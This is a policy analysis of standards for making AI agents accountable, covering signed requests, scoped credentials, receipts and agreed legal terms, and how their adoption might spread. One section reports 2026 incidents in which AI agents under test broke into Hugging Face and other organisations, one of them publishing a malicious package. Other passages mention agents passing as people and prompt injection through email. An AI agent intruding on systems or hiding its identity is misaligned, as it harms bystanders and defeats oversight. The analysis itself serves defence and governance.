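Phishing was about a third as likely as clean mail to pass DMARC. The sample for that month had about 2 billion clean messages and 218,079 phishing messages. Roughly 1 in 26,000 messages that passed was phishing, compared with 1 in 7,000 of those that did not. Passing was modest evidence that a message was clean, but not passing was little evidence of phishing, since 70% of clean mail did not pass either. The sample leaves out mail that filters blocked before delivery, and the detectors covered only phishing that contained links.

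Cloudflare, which also sells email security, reports a far higher figure, with 89% of unwanted messages passing authentication checks. Unwanted mail includes more than phishing, and Cloudflare may use a looser standard for passing than DMARC does. The two figures therefore do not show that criminals' use of authentication rose from 10% to 89%.

Phishing has continued as authentication has spread. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023. Many of these attacks may not have involved a forged domain, so the total is a poor test of whether DMARC prevents forgery.

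A valid DKIM signature shows that a message came through the domain's signing system and that the signed parts have not changed since, but not whether the domain's owner is honest or who was using the account. Signatures can still make fraud harder, because criminals who cannot forge a bank's domain have to use a new domain with no reputation or break into an account that already has a good reputation.

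Receivers still need other evidence to judge an authenticated message. Luo and colleagues built a detector that considered how much phishing each network had recently sent. During four and a half months of regular use at Barracuda, it found 3 to 5% more attacks that the company's existing detectors had missed.

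## AI-agent accountability standards: what they do and whom they protect

A signature on an AI agent's request, like one on an email, links the message to a domain but does not show that the domain's owner is honest. A business that deals with an agent may also want to know who authorised it, what it did and what terms it accepted. Engineers and lawyers are developing separate standards for these purposes, which differ in who bears the burden and who benefits.

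Suppose Nora asks an AI agent operated by a travel company to book her two nights in Lisbon for no more than €300. The agent finds a hotel that charges €280 and refunds the full price if she cancels by the day before.

### Signed requests that identify the agent

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

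The travel company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its website. Its agent signs the booking request with the private key and adds a header that gives the public key's address. The hotel's server, or a company that filters traffic for the hotel, fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature covers the hotel's web address and has an expiry time, so someone who copies the request cannot use it at another site and can reuse it at the hotel's site only until that time.

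The hotel then knows that whoever controls the travel company's address vouches for the key. According to Meunier and Major, this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon its address and set up a new one, so the standard mainly serves honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

Many people may also share one agent. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes access to OpenAI's agent as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. If a user made a fraudulent booking through the agent, the hotel could trace the signature to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to work out which user was responsible.

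The travel company pays for the signing. It becomes harder to impersonate, and it also gains if hotels admit its agent more readily. The hotel can reliably set different limits for different agents. If the hotel does not check signatures, it treats the request like any other. If the agent does not sign, the hotel is in much the same position as Bob with an unsigned email, and has no equivalent of a DMARC policy to consult. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a program, a person or someone trying to avoid detection.

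According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent software and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well. A site that refused every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name would therefore turn away genuine ones.

Websites can recognise many AI agents without help from the agents' operators. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six agents visit test websites protected by different defences. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, the request headers and the browser. Trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot.

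This method, called fingerprinting, needs nothing from the operator. But the researchers used their own computers to represent human visitors, so the method might make more mistakes on a busy site with a wider range of visitors. Fingerprinting also identifies only the type of software, and two companies may run the same type. The hotel could therefore use it to block an agent but might not learn whom to ask for compensation.

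### Credentials that show who gave permission

Nora could let the agent book by giving it the password to her hotel account. *Back to the Future*, by specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such sharing as a common pattern. The hotel then cannot tell Nora's actions from the agent's, and the agent can do anything in the account that she can, including changing her personal details.

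OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many screens that ask whether to let one app use another, allows a narrower permission. The hotel gives the agent a token, a piece of data that stands for Nora's permission to make bookings and nothing else. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details such as a price limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses payment mandates, which put the limit in a statement the customer signs. The hotel or a payment company can then compare the €280 charge with Nora's €300 limit. AAuth and x401 are other proposals for showing an agent's authority.

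Long chains of agents are harder to handle. The travel company's agent might pass the booking to a wholesaler's agent, which passes it to the hotel. Each step should keep or narrow Nora's permission, so no agent in the chain can spend more than she allowed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that OAuth handles one step well but has no standard way to verify a chain.

Otsuka and colleagues also assess proposals from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, for showing that an agent is acting on a person's behalf and is not that person. The proposals rely on asking the person to approve actions, and they think such approval cannot keep pace with agents that work on their own. NIST's specialists also worry that people who receive too many requests will click "allow" without reading them.

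The hotel and the travel company both have to change their systems. Nora gains a limit on what the agent can do, and the hotel gains evidence in case she later denies giving permission. If the hotel does not offer limited permissions, the agent has to use Nora's password or fill in the booking form as an ordinary visitor would. A price limit may still work if her bank enforces it, because the bank can refuse a larger charge whatever the hotel has installed.

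A company can get most of these benefits by itself when its own agents use its own systems, because it controls both ends, as firms did when they adopted SSH. NIST's specialists say that suitable standards for such settings already exist, and that dealings with consumers are harder because a business has little control over the agents its customers bring.

### Receipts from the service that took the order

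Nora still has only the travel company's account of what its agent did. A faulty agent may record its actions wrongly, and a dishonest company can edit the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service receiving a request writes a receipt for the customer.

Nora's token contains a public encryption key, and the token's issuer signs the whole token so that nobody can substitute another key. After taking the booking, the hotel's server writes a receipt that gives the type of action, the time and the outcome. It also includes hashes of the request and the response, which are short codes computed from each text that change if the text is altered. The server encrypts these details with Nora's key, signs the result with the hotel's own key and sends it to a public log designed to expose later tampering. Nora can use the token to find her receipt,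 then check and decrypt it.

Suppose the hotel's response gave the price as €280, but the travel company shows Nora an edited copy with the price changed to €300. The hash of the edited copy does not match the one in the receipt, so she knows that someone changed the text, but she cannot learn the true price from the hash.

The hotel does work that benefits Nora. Creating a receipt takes little computing time. On an ordinary laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to reach a log over the internet. The hotel also has to protect a signing key and connect its booking system to the log, and it gets no protection in return. Its incentives resemble those of a network that filters out forged packets to protect other networks.

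If the hotel has not adopted Sello, Nora gets no receipt, and she cannot tell from an empty log whether the agent did nothing or used services that issue no receipts. If an agent calls four services, each with an independent 50% chance of issuing receipts, Nora would have a complete record only one time in 16. An operator with something to hide could also choose services that issue no receipts.

Other gaps would remain even with full adoption. The log's operator could give Nora ten of her receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten she received would still pass every check. A hotel working with a dishonest operator could sign a false receipt.

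Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that the receiving service doesn't sign the record in any of them. His description of one, Signet, seems to contradict this, because the server that receives the agent's call signs its response with its own key. Sello may still be the only one of the eight with all the features he wants, but he chose those features and also designed Sello.

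### Agreed terms and a place to settle disputes

Suppose Nora cancels two days before arrival and the hotel refuses a refund, citing stricter terms on its website. She believes the terms were different when the agent booked. The Legal Context Protocol is meant to settle which version applied. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers disputes outside the courts, launched it in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger.

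The hotel places a file at a standard address on its domain. In the protocol's worked example, the file links to the seller's terms and gives their hash. The agent reads the terms before paying and checks that they match the hash. The payment record includes the hash, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If they disagree later, either side can hash its copy and compare the result with the hash in the payment record. The file can also name the governing law and the body that will hear a dispute.

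The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable. Elsewhere, the association says the protocol does not solve mistakes by AI models or questions about an agent's authority. If the agent had misread the refund rule, a perfect record would help the hotel, because it would prove which terms the agent had accepted. Nora could still argue that the agent had no authority to accept them, and the protocol's documentation says a signature alone does not resolve that question.

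Publishing a file takes the hotel little work once its lawyers have approved the terms. The travel company has to make its agent read the terms and keep a copy. If only the hotel takes part, its terms are easy to find, but it cannot prove which version the agent saw. If only the travel company takes part, it can save a copy of the hotel's web page, but the hotel may dispute that the copy is genuine.

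| Standard | Who does most of the work | Who gains most | If only one side has adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Operator | Operator and website | The website relies on older ways of recognising agents |
| Credentials | Operator and service | Customer and service | The agent uses the customer's password or acts as an ordinary visitor |
| Receipts | Service | Customer | The customer gets no receipt |
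| Agreed terms | Seller and operator | Whichever side the record supports | Each side has only its own records |

### Counterparties who could join and bystanders who never chose to

These standards mostly protect the people who take part in them, but there are exceptions. A bank that enforces Nora's price limit protects her even at hotels that have adopted none of the standards. A website that does not check signatures could still benefit by storing them and asking someone else to verify them after an incident, provided the operator's public key was still available. Common server settings do not record the headers that contain the signatures, so the website would have to set up this logging in advance.

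An operator that signs everything may also take more care on every site, since it cannot tell which sites keep the signatures. Hidden transmitters in cars similarly deterred thieves, who could not tell which cars had them. But an operator planning something harmful can stop signing, while thieves could not remove a transmitter they did not know about.

Adoption can also harm outsiders. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for website owners, warns that blocking all unsigned traffic would lock out legitimate visitors, including people using most browsers. Small operators may face obstacles even after they adopt. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an operator that wants Cloudflare to recognise its agent has to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, so a small travel company could sign every request correctly and still not qualify.

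The hotel in the example is a counterparty that could join. It wants bookings, and it may be able to start checking signatures by changing a setting with the company that filters its traffic. A bystander has no such relationship with the agent. Suppose the agent overloads a local museum's website while looking for rooms. The museum has sold nothing to Nora, has no agreement with the travel company, and has given the agent no credential. It would have no reason to send Nora a receipt.

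*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules. In the third, the open internet, agents may meet strangers with no common authority, and one organisation's controls cannot cover them all. Credentials, receipts and agreed terms work best in the first two settings, where the parties already have some connection. Signed requests need no prior relationship, so of the four measures, only they could readily help the museum. Even then, the museum would have to check or store the signatures, and the agent would have to sign its requests.

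### The 2026 intrusions by agents under test

In 2026, several organisations became bystanders in this sense. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

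Identification could have helped the victims trace the attacks. If the agents' requests had carried valid OpenAI signatures, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the requests. It could also have grouped the signed requests in its logs to see which systems the agents had reached. Other potential targets could have searched their own logs for the same signature.

Identification alone would not have stopped the agents. A valid signature does not show that a request is harmless, and a signed request can exploit a security flaw as easily as an unsigned one. Hugging Face could have blocked requests carrying OpenAI's signature once it recognised the attack, but the agents might then have sent unsigned requests, which almost every public website has to accept.

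The agents might not have signed their traffic. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so it had little reason to prepare them to identify themselves to outside websites. An operator can add signatures at the point where traffic is expected to leave its network, beyond the agent's control, but an agent that escapes by another route would avoid the signing system.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Signed requests, which identify visitors to a website, would have done little to help the owners of those systems, because their own computers had fetched and run the package. The owners would have needed proof of who published it.

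The other agent standards would have added little. A Sello receipt goes to the agent's owner, and a service can create one only if the agent presents a suitable token. An intruder has no reason to present one or to agree to a victim's terms. But better credentials can help a victim defend itself. NIST's specialists note that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and recommend tokens that work only with a secret key, so that a token stolen without the key is useless. This protects the victim whether or not the intruder's operator has adopted any standard.

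### Who signs, who checks and what has no known users

Web Bot Auth is in use, but few agent developers have adopted it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome-like browsers on home or local connections, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

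The index came out in February 2026, before Google started signing. Google wrote in its documentation log for 4 May that some of its software was beginning to use the standard, and it still calls this an experiment. According to CHEQ, which sells protection against unwanted bots, Shopify announced in May that it signs requests from its own bots and gives authenticated agents higher traffic limits.

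A sample of 30 also misses some signers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members of the signed-agent category that Cloudflare introduced in August 2025. The last two supply browsers for other companies' agents, so one signature may cover many operators. The guide at specification.website also lists Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish keys. A published key shows that a company can sign its requests, but not how many of them it signs.

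Large intermediaries do much of the checking. Cloudflare checks signatures for its customers, and the technical blog post *web-bot-auth* says that Vercel and Amazon's web firewall do too. Google says that major bot-detection and traffic-filtering services support the standard. Fayolle and colleagues cite a survey in which 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Probably fewer websites act on the signatures, because a site can have access to the feature without using it.

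If one agent in 30 signed and every Cloudflare customer checked signatures, the standard would still be far from general coverage, reaching roughly 0.8% of agent-website pairings (1/30 × 22.7%). The share of traffic covered could be much higher, since ChatGPT has far more users than most agents.

Most of the evidence on credentials concerns what organisations do internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. An agent with its own identity inside a company does not necessarily reveal that identity to a hotel. Agents widely use the Model Context Protocol to reach outside tools, but this is not evidence of accountability, because Otsuka and colleagues describe identity as outside the protocol's scope by design.

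Sello had no users when Figuera finished his paper at the end of May 2026. He wrote that services had no reason to issue receipts because no regulator, business partner or customer was asking for them.

Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair were among the founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol, but contributing to a standard does not commit a company to using it. The association's announcement names no seller that has published terms in the new format and gives no number of purchases made under it. Searching a large set of shopping sites for the standard file would give a first measure of adoption, much as surveys of DMARC records do for email.

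### Official work and what it obliges anyone to do

The technical standard furthest along, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is still a draft. Its history shows that a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force took it up on 1 September 2026. The group may still change it, and even a finished version would be voluntary. Meunier and Major's draft lets operators choose whether to sign requests and lets websites decide how to treat unsigned ones.

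NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. It used public comments on the paper to identify common problems, and it plans further publications and an online collection of resources. Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in the concept paper. In February 2026, NIST also began a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, covering security, identity, authorisation and agents' ability to work together. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* complains that the initiative does not mention legal terms or disputes. None of this work binds a private company unless a law, regulator or contract requires the company to follow it.

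The same is true of work at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. An ITU focus group prepares material for the committees that write the agency's recommendations, but it cannot adopt recommendations. The recommendations are voluntary too, unless a country writes them into law.

China issues both mandatory and recommended national standards. Under its standard for connecting agents to one another, companies would have to identify their agents only if the standard were mandatory on that point, or if a law or contract required them to follow it. China already has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, which Otsuka and colleagues include in their survey of five jurisdictions. But a hotel cannot learn from a label on a picture or text which company runs the agent that sent a booking.

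The European Union's AI Act also contains binding transparency duties, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. That is different from signing requests to a hotel's server. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and no US federal law on AI identity.

Ordinary law still applies to operators. The American Arbitration Association notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no person reviews what they do. If a booking like Nora's came under such a law, the travel company could not escape the contract merely because a program had made it. The hotel would still have to prove which company ran the program and what it had agreed to.

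## Which adoption mechanisms work for agent standards

The hotel could more easily prove who ran the program if the travel company signed its agent's requests. Whether the company does so depends on the benefits and expense of signing. The mechanisms that spread email authentication and HTTPS worked by making adoption more worthwhile, and some of them could do the same for signing agent requests.

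### When signing pays for an operator

Suppose a small operator earns $500 a month from its agent's transactions, all worth the same, and would pay $100 a month to adopt a standard for signed requests. Some of the services it deals with check signatures and could reward agents that sign or refuse agents that don't.

If these services only accept 10% more of the operator's transactions once it signs, the operator gains at most $50 a month, even if every service checks. That is less than the $100 a month adoption costs, so adoption never pays. If the services refuse unsigned agents, an operator that doesn't sign loses all its business with them. Adoption then pays once they cover more than 20% of its transactions, since 20% of $500 is $100.

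| Monthly earnings from agents | Monthly cost of adopting | Coverage needed if services refuse unsigned agents | Coverage needed if services accept 10% more from signers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $80 | $100 | Never pays | Never pays |
| $500 | $100 | 20% | Never pays |
| $5,000 | $100 | 2% | 20% |
| $80 | $5 | 6% | 63% |
| $500 | $5 | 1% | 10% |
| $5,000 | $5 | 0.1% | 1% |

*Coverage is the share of the operator's transactions that go to services that check.*

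A modest reward, such as the higher traffic limits Shopify gives authenticated agents, may be enough to persuade a large operator to sign. At a cost of $100, the smallest operator in the table would give up its agent business rather than sign, no matter how much unsigned traffic is refused. It would sign if the cost fell to $5.

To refuse unsigned agents, services must also recognise them. An unsigned agent can open the hotel's ordinary booking page and pass for a person. If services that check catch only 40% of unsigned agents, the $500 operator recovers the cost of signing only once coverage reaches 50%. If they catch fewer than 20%, it never does. Fingerprinting can catch some unsigned agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce disclosure, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to screen out programs.

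Gmail and other mailbox providers can require authentication from every bulk sender, whether a person or a program wrote the message. A website that refuses unsigned requests from agents must still accept them from people, so it has to tell the two apart.

### Refusal by content networks, payment networks and marketplaces

Cloudflare is the closest equivalent to a dominant receiver for agents, because it filters visitors for so many websites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Cloudflare moved to block AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, unless a site permits them. That shows how quickly a network can change a default. But the rule depends on the site's permission, not on a signature, and sites can refuse crawlers more easily than they can refuse customers. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for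 every visitor it sent back, so a publisher lost little by blocking it, whereas a hotel that blocks Nora's agent loses a booking.

A network needs many agents to sign their requests before it can refuse unsigned ones. So few developers have adopted signing that a hotel refusing unsigned requests from agents now would turn away most agents. Cloudflare could copy Google's approach to bulk email by first slowing a small share of unsigned requests from high-volume agents, then refusing more as operators comply. If this fails, it will probably be because agents respond by posing as people.

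Bandara and colleagues oppose blanket blocking of agents. They argue that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, and that websites should limit how fast it makes requests. Their proposal leaves room for signing, because a website can limit an operator's requests only if it can tell which requests come from that operator. An operator without a stable identity can evade the limit by making its requests look like they come from many visitors.

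Payment networks are better placed because they have contracts with the banks on both sides of a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay went live in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cardholders. Reid and colleagues report that the merchant and both banks can recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. A network needs this ability before it can decline purchases by agents that do not identify themselves, a step it could take later. Even then, it would miss an agent that types Nora's card number into an ordinary checkout page, and it could not help the museum, which sells nothing to the agent.

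Payment could also encourage services to issue receipts, which they currently have no incentive to do. Figuera suggests tying receipts to settlement, so that a service gets paid only if it issues one. That would work if the payment network had so many buyers that sellers would lose too much business by leaving. Otherwise, a seller such as a hotel could take payment another way.

Marketplaces could set conditions for listing an agent or a tool, but the official registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers has done little of this. Bucknall and colleagues report that it relies on community moderation and has left source-code scanning to a later version. A marketplace that wants to attract listings has reason to postpone strict checks, and developers it rejects can publish elsewhere.

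### Public policy records

An operator could publish the agent equivalent of a DMARC record, declaring that its agents sign every request. A hotel could then refuse any unsigned request made in that operator's name. The operator would first have to sign every request, which Google does not yet do for its Google-Agent software.

Such a record would also stop less abuse than DMARC does. A forger uses a bank's name because readers trust it. An abusive agent rarely needs anyone's name to overload a website or search it for flaws, so it can avoid the policy by leaving the name out.

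*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more ambitious public registry that records what each agent may do. An entry might let an agent commit its owner to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A business would check the agent's key against the registry, and a transaction outside those limits would fail, just as a card payment fails when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.

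If the hotel can look up Nora's €300 limit, it has a reason to charge €300 for a room it would have sold for €280. The registry could avoid this by revealing only whether a proposed price is within the limit. It would also need a way to stop the hotel from finding the limit by trying one price after another.

Bandara and colleagues propose that websites also publish a policy, in a file called agents.txt, stating what access they give to which agents. It would replace robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid but depends on them to comply. The agent would have to obey the site's policy, whereas a sender using DMARC asks the receiver to enforce the sender's policy. Honest operators might welcome clear instructions, but dishonest ones could ignore agents.txt as easily as robots.txt unless a company such as Cloudflare enforced it.

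### Free tools and defaults in agent software

Bucknall and colleagues draw three proposals from the history of HTTPS. Developers could build free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. The official software kits could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for critical servers. These measures would protect agents and their users from bad tools. Extending them to agent identity would require kits that create a key, publish it and sign every request unless the developer turns this off.

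MCP's history shows what can go wrong with such kits. Its specification added authorisation as an optional feature in March 2025, with a method that lets an agent's software register itself with a server it has never dealt with. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this correctly. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found a flaw in this registration step in 96.6% of the live servers they tested. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback for compatibility.

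A default can also spread a weakness. In April 2026, OX Security reported that the official MCP kits passed certain start-up commands to the computer's operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could alter an agent's configuration could run any program. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes a trusted configuration and that application developers must supply the safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its developer published a new file describing it. Adding a signing default to the kits now would be easier than adding it after another hundred thousand servers depend on them.

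Free signing is not enough if nobody knows who is behind the key. Reid and colleagues note that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, because no widely trusted organisation issues agent credentials and none has the standing or funding to start. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for those that people run themselves. They suggest that a standards body could issue credentials with government money. A new issuer would have a harder start than Let's Encrypt, whose certificates already worked in nearly every browser, because few services would check agent credentials at first.

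Coding agents might make defaults unusually powerful. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If the makers of a few popular coding agents set them to include signing by default in the code they write, many developers would adopt it without deciding to, as web hosts' customers did with HTTPS.

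Support from existing software is still uneven. The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, defines points at which a separate program can allow, change or block an agent's action before it takes effect. A month later, none of three major agent frameworks had built it in, according to *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026). It is too early to conclude that they won't. Even if every framework included these controls by default, some operators would remove them, including those with the most to hide.

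### Liability shifts and insurance

The chip-card liability shift applied to banks and shops that the card networks could always find, but the operator of an unsigned agent may be untraceable. A workable rule for agents would therefore make the service that accepted the unsigned agent liable for the loss, giving it a reason to refuse such agents. Arbel and colleagues similarly propose joint liability for businesses that fail to verify an agent's credentials.

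Suppose a hotel earns $20 on each booking from an unsigned agent, and one in 20 of these bookings leads to a $600 loss that falls on a bank. If a new rule moved that loss to the hotel, it would average $30 per booking, more than the hotel earns, and the hotel would stop accepting unsigned agents. If only one booking in 50 led to a loss, the average would be $12 and the hotel would keep accepting them. Unlike a ban, the rule would exclude unsigned agents only where the losses they caused exceeded the earnings they brought in.

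Card networks are best placed to introduce such a rule, and they can get the information they need by recognising agents' purchases, as Agent Pay does. But the museum cannot get compensation through a contract between banks and merchants, so it would have to go to court.

Courts can already hold companies responsible for their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. The customer knew whom to claim against because the chatbot was on the airline's website, but someone harmed by an anonymous agent's visit might not know who is responsible for the agent.

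Insurers could reward adoption with lower premiums. A discount of $60 a month for signing would cut the $500 operator's net cost of signing from $100 to $40. Signing would then pay for itself at 8% coverage if services refuse unsigned agents, and at 80% if they only accept 10% more from signers. An insurer would need evidence that signing reduces claims to justify the discount, and that evidence is hard to collect while few agents sign.

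Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which makes an operator pay even if it took every precaution, could discourage the use of agents if operators have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are promoting their own system for registering agents, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Strict liability might also create the demand that persuades insurers to offer cover. Liability and insurance have little influence on an uninsured operator with no assets.

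### Procurement and law

Large buyers could make signing a condition of purchase. Montenegro argues that these buyers cannot currently judge what an outside supplier's agent can do, so a careful supplier has no convincing way to stand out from one that merely claims to be careful. He recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose their agents' capabilities, much as some software contracts require a list of components.

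A directive like the one for US agencies' email would achieve little for AI agents if outside websites did not check the agents' signatures. A government could start by having its own agents sign and its own websites check signatures. A tax office that let only signed agents file returns would be a dominant receiver, because taxpayers cannot file elsewhere. However, if buyers required signing only inside their own networks, suppliers could switch it on for those customers alone, and signing might spread no further than IPsec did.

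Arbel and colleagues want the law to require AI agents that take economically significant actions to act through a registered entity with an identifiable human owner. Businesses and platforms would also have to check the entity's credentials, as banks check their customers. Penalties would include exclusion from legitimate financial services. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and activities that put strangers at risk, such as driving.

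European law already provides a partial basis for receipts. Figuera cites two articles of the EU's AI Act: Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26, which requires those who deploy them to keep the logs for six months. Neither article specifies a receipt format, so companies could comply with logs they write themselves. The law would help Sello only if a regulator specified independent receipts.

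Lawsuits pressure operators without specifying any standard. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged attacks, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. By then, OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. But lawsuits and registration laws may not reach an agent whose operator is unknown or is in a country that will not cooperate.

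### Voluntary or required adoption

The main weakness of Bucknall and colleagues' plan, which they acknowledge, is that tooling, defaults and mandates can't spread a secure feature until the protocol defines it, and many important features for agents remain undefined. The best reply is that this makes early work on specifications more urgent, since they become harder to change with each new server.

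Arbel and colleagues accept that markets would create some demand for identification. A lender, for example, would want to know whom to pursue if an agent's owner failed to repay. But they give four reasons this demand will fall short. People hit by a self-driving car never chose to deal with its operator. A deceptive agent can present false credentials. A money launderer and his customer may both prefer to stay anonymous. And a business may choose not to check because it cannot be blamed for what it does not know.

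The first reason is the strongest, because neither lower costs nor wider adoption would give a stranger the chance to choose. Criminals will not register either, but registration would still help after an accident caused by an operator that obeys the law. The injured person would not have had to check anything beforehand, just as a pedestrian benefits from number plates without reading them. Arbel and colleagues add that unregistered agents would struggle to use the legitimate economy. That would seriously hinder fraud, but it would do much less to stop an intruder that buys nothing.

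Supporters of industry-led voluntary standards can point to MCP, which spread without any mandate, and to the internet's own protocols. In the 1980s these protocols competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival set backed by the European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM. Bucknall and colleagues recount that international committees spent years writing OSI specifications before anyone had working software, and that the results were too complex to implement easily. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were discussing OSI in emails sent over the protocols they meant to replace. Government requirements to use OSI faded. A law that prescribed an agent standard today could likewise commit everyone to the wrong one.

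Montenegro doubts that MCP's success will carry over. He argues that a common format for communication threatens no company's position, but cloud companies compete through their agent catalogues, management rules and logs. They are unlikely to let a rival's system control these. Six days after the Agent Control Standard appeared, Microsoft released its own Agent Control Specification, with incompatible details.

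Email authentication also began with competing proposals, so two rivals at launch are weak evidence of permanent division. Montenegro himself finds that methods of proving identity are converging, since Amazon's agent platform accepts Microsoft's identity system. His argument therefore suggests that voluntary adoption is more likely for signed requests than for shared rules on what agents may do or where companies keep the evidence. He thinks regulation could overcome the division, as he says it did for the login standards SAML and OAuth. But OAuth also let people connect apps without sharing passwords, so companies had a reason to adopt it without regulation.

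A few companies can control a standard even when it is industry-led. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, has eight top-tier members, the most its charter allows, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cloudflare. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years, and MCP's two lead maintainers are appointed for life. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power, and they allow that concentrated control may help leaders impose security features. But companies that write a voluntary standard, sign with it and check it for others could also make it unavoidable, as Google and Yahoo did with DMARC.

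The two camps could agree that engineers should write and test the standards before anyone requires them, but they would still disagree about whether voluntary adoption is enough after that. It may be enough between a hotel and a travel company, which can refuse to deal with each other, but it offers much less to the museum, which cannot refuse an agent it does not recognise.

### Where the comparison with email breaks down

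Names matter less when software can create them in bulk. Reid and colleagues report that researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Email fraudsters also discard domains, but an agent with a bad record can return under a new name almost immediately, and one person who controls many agents can have them vouch for each other.

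Making new identities expensive would help deter fraudsters from replacing blocked ones. Suppose a fraudster pays $10 for an identity and steals $50 before services block it. If the fraudster also had to forfeit a $50 deposit, the $40 profit would become a $10 loss. An honest operator would get the deposit back but would need the $50 up front. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each legal entity to discourage mass renaming in the same way.

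Even a permanent identity is weak evidence of how its holder will behave. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an honest agent can misuse real authority after reading an attacker's instructions, for example in an email. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved well for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside server. A signature on the malicious version would have shown only that it came from the same publisher.

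Competing standards can also keep each other below the adoption threshold. Suppose two incompatible standards each cover 15% of the $500 operator's transactions, and each service refuses agents that lack its standard. Adopting either one saves $75 and costs $100, so the operator adopts neither. If the services agreed on one standard, adopting it would save $150. DMARC avoided this problem by accepting either SPF or DKIM.

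Minimal compliance is the failure most likely to carry over from email. Montenegro expects many companies to start agent-governance programs over the next 18 months, and warns that auditors can count registrations and certificates more easily than they can judge whether an agent has too much authority. An operator might sign a few requests and publish a contact address that nobody reads, much as many domain holders published a DMARC policy of "none" and asked for no reports. To prevent this, a requirement could include a deadline for signing every request and a test of whether the operator answers complaints.

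### Privacy, anonymous use and small operators

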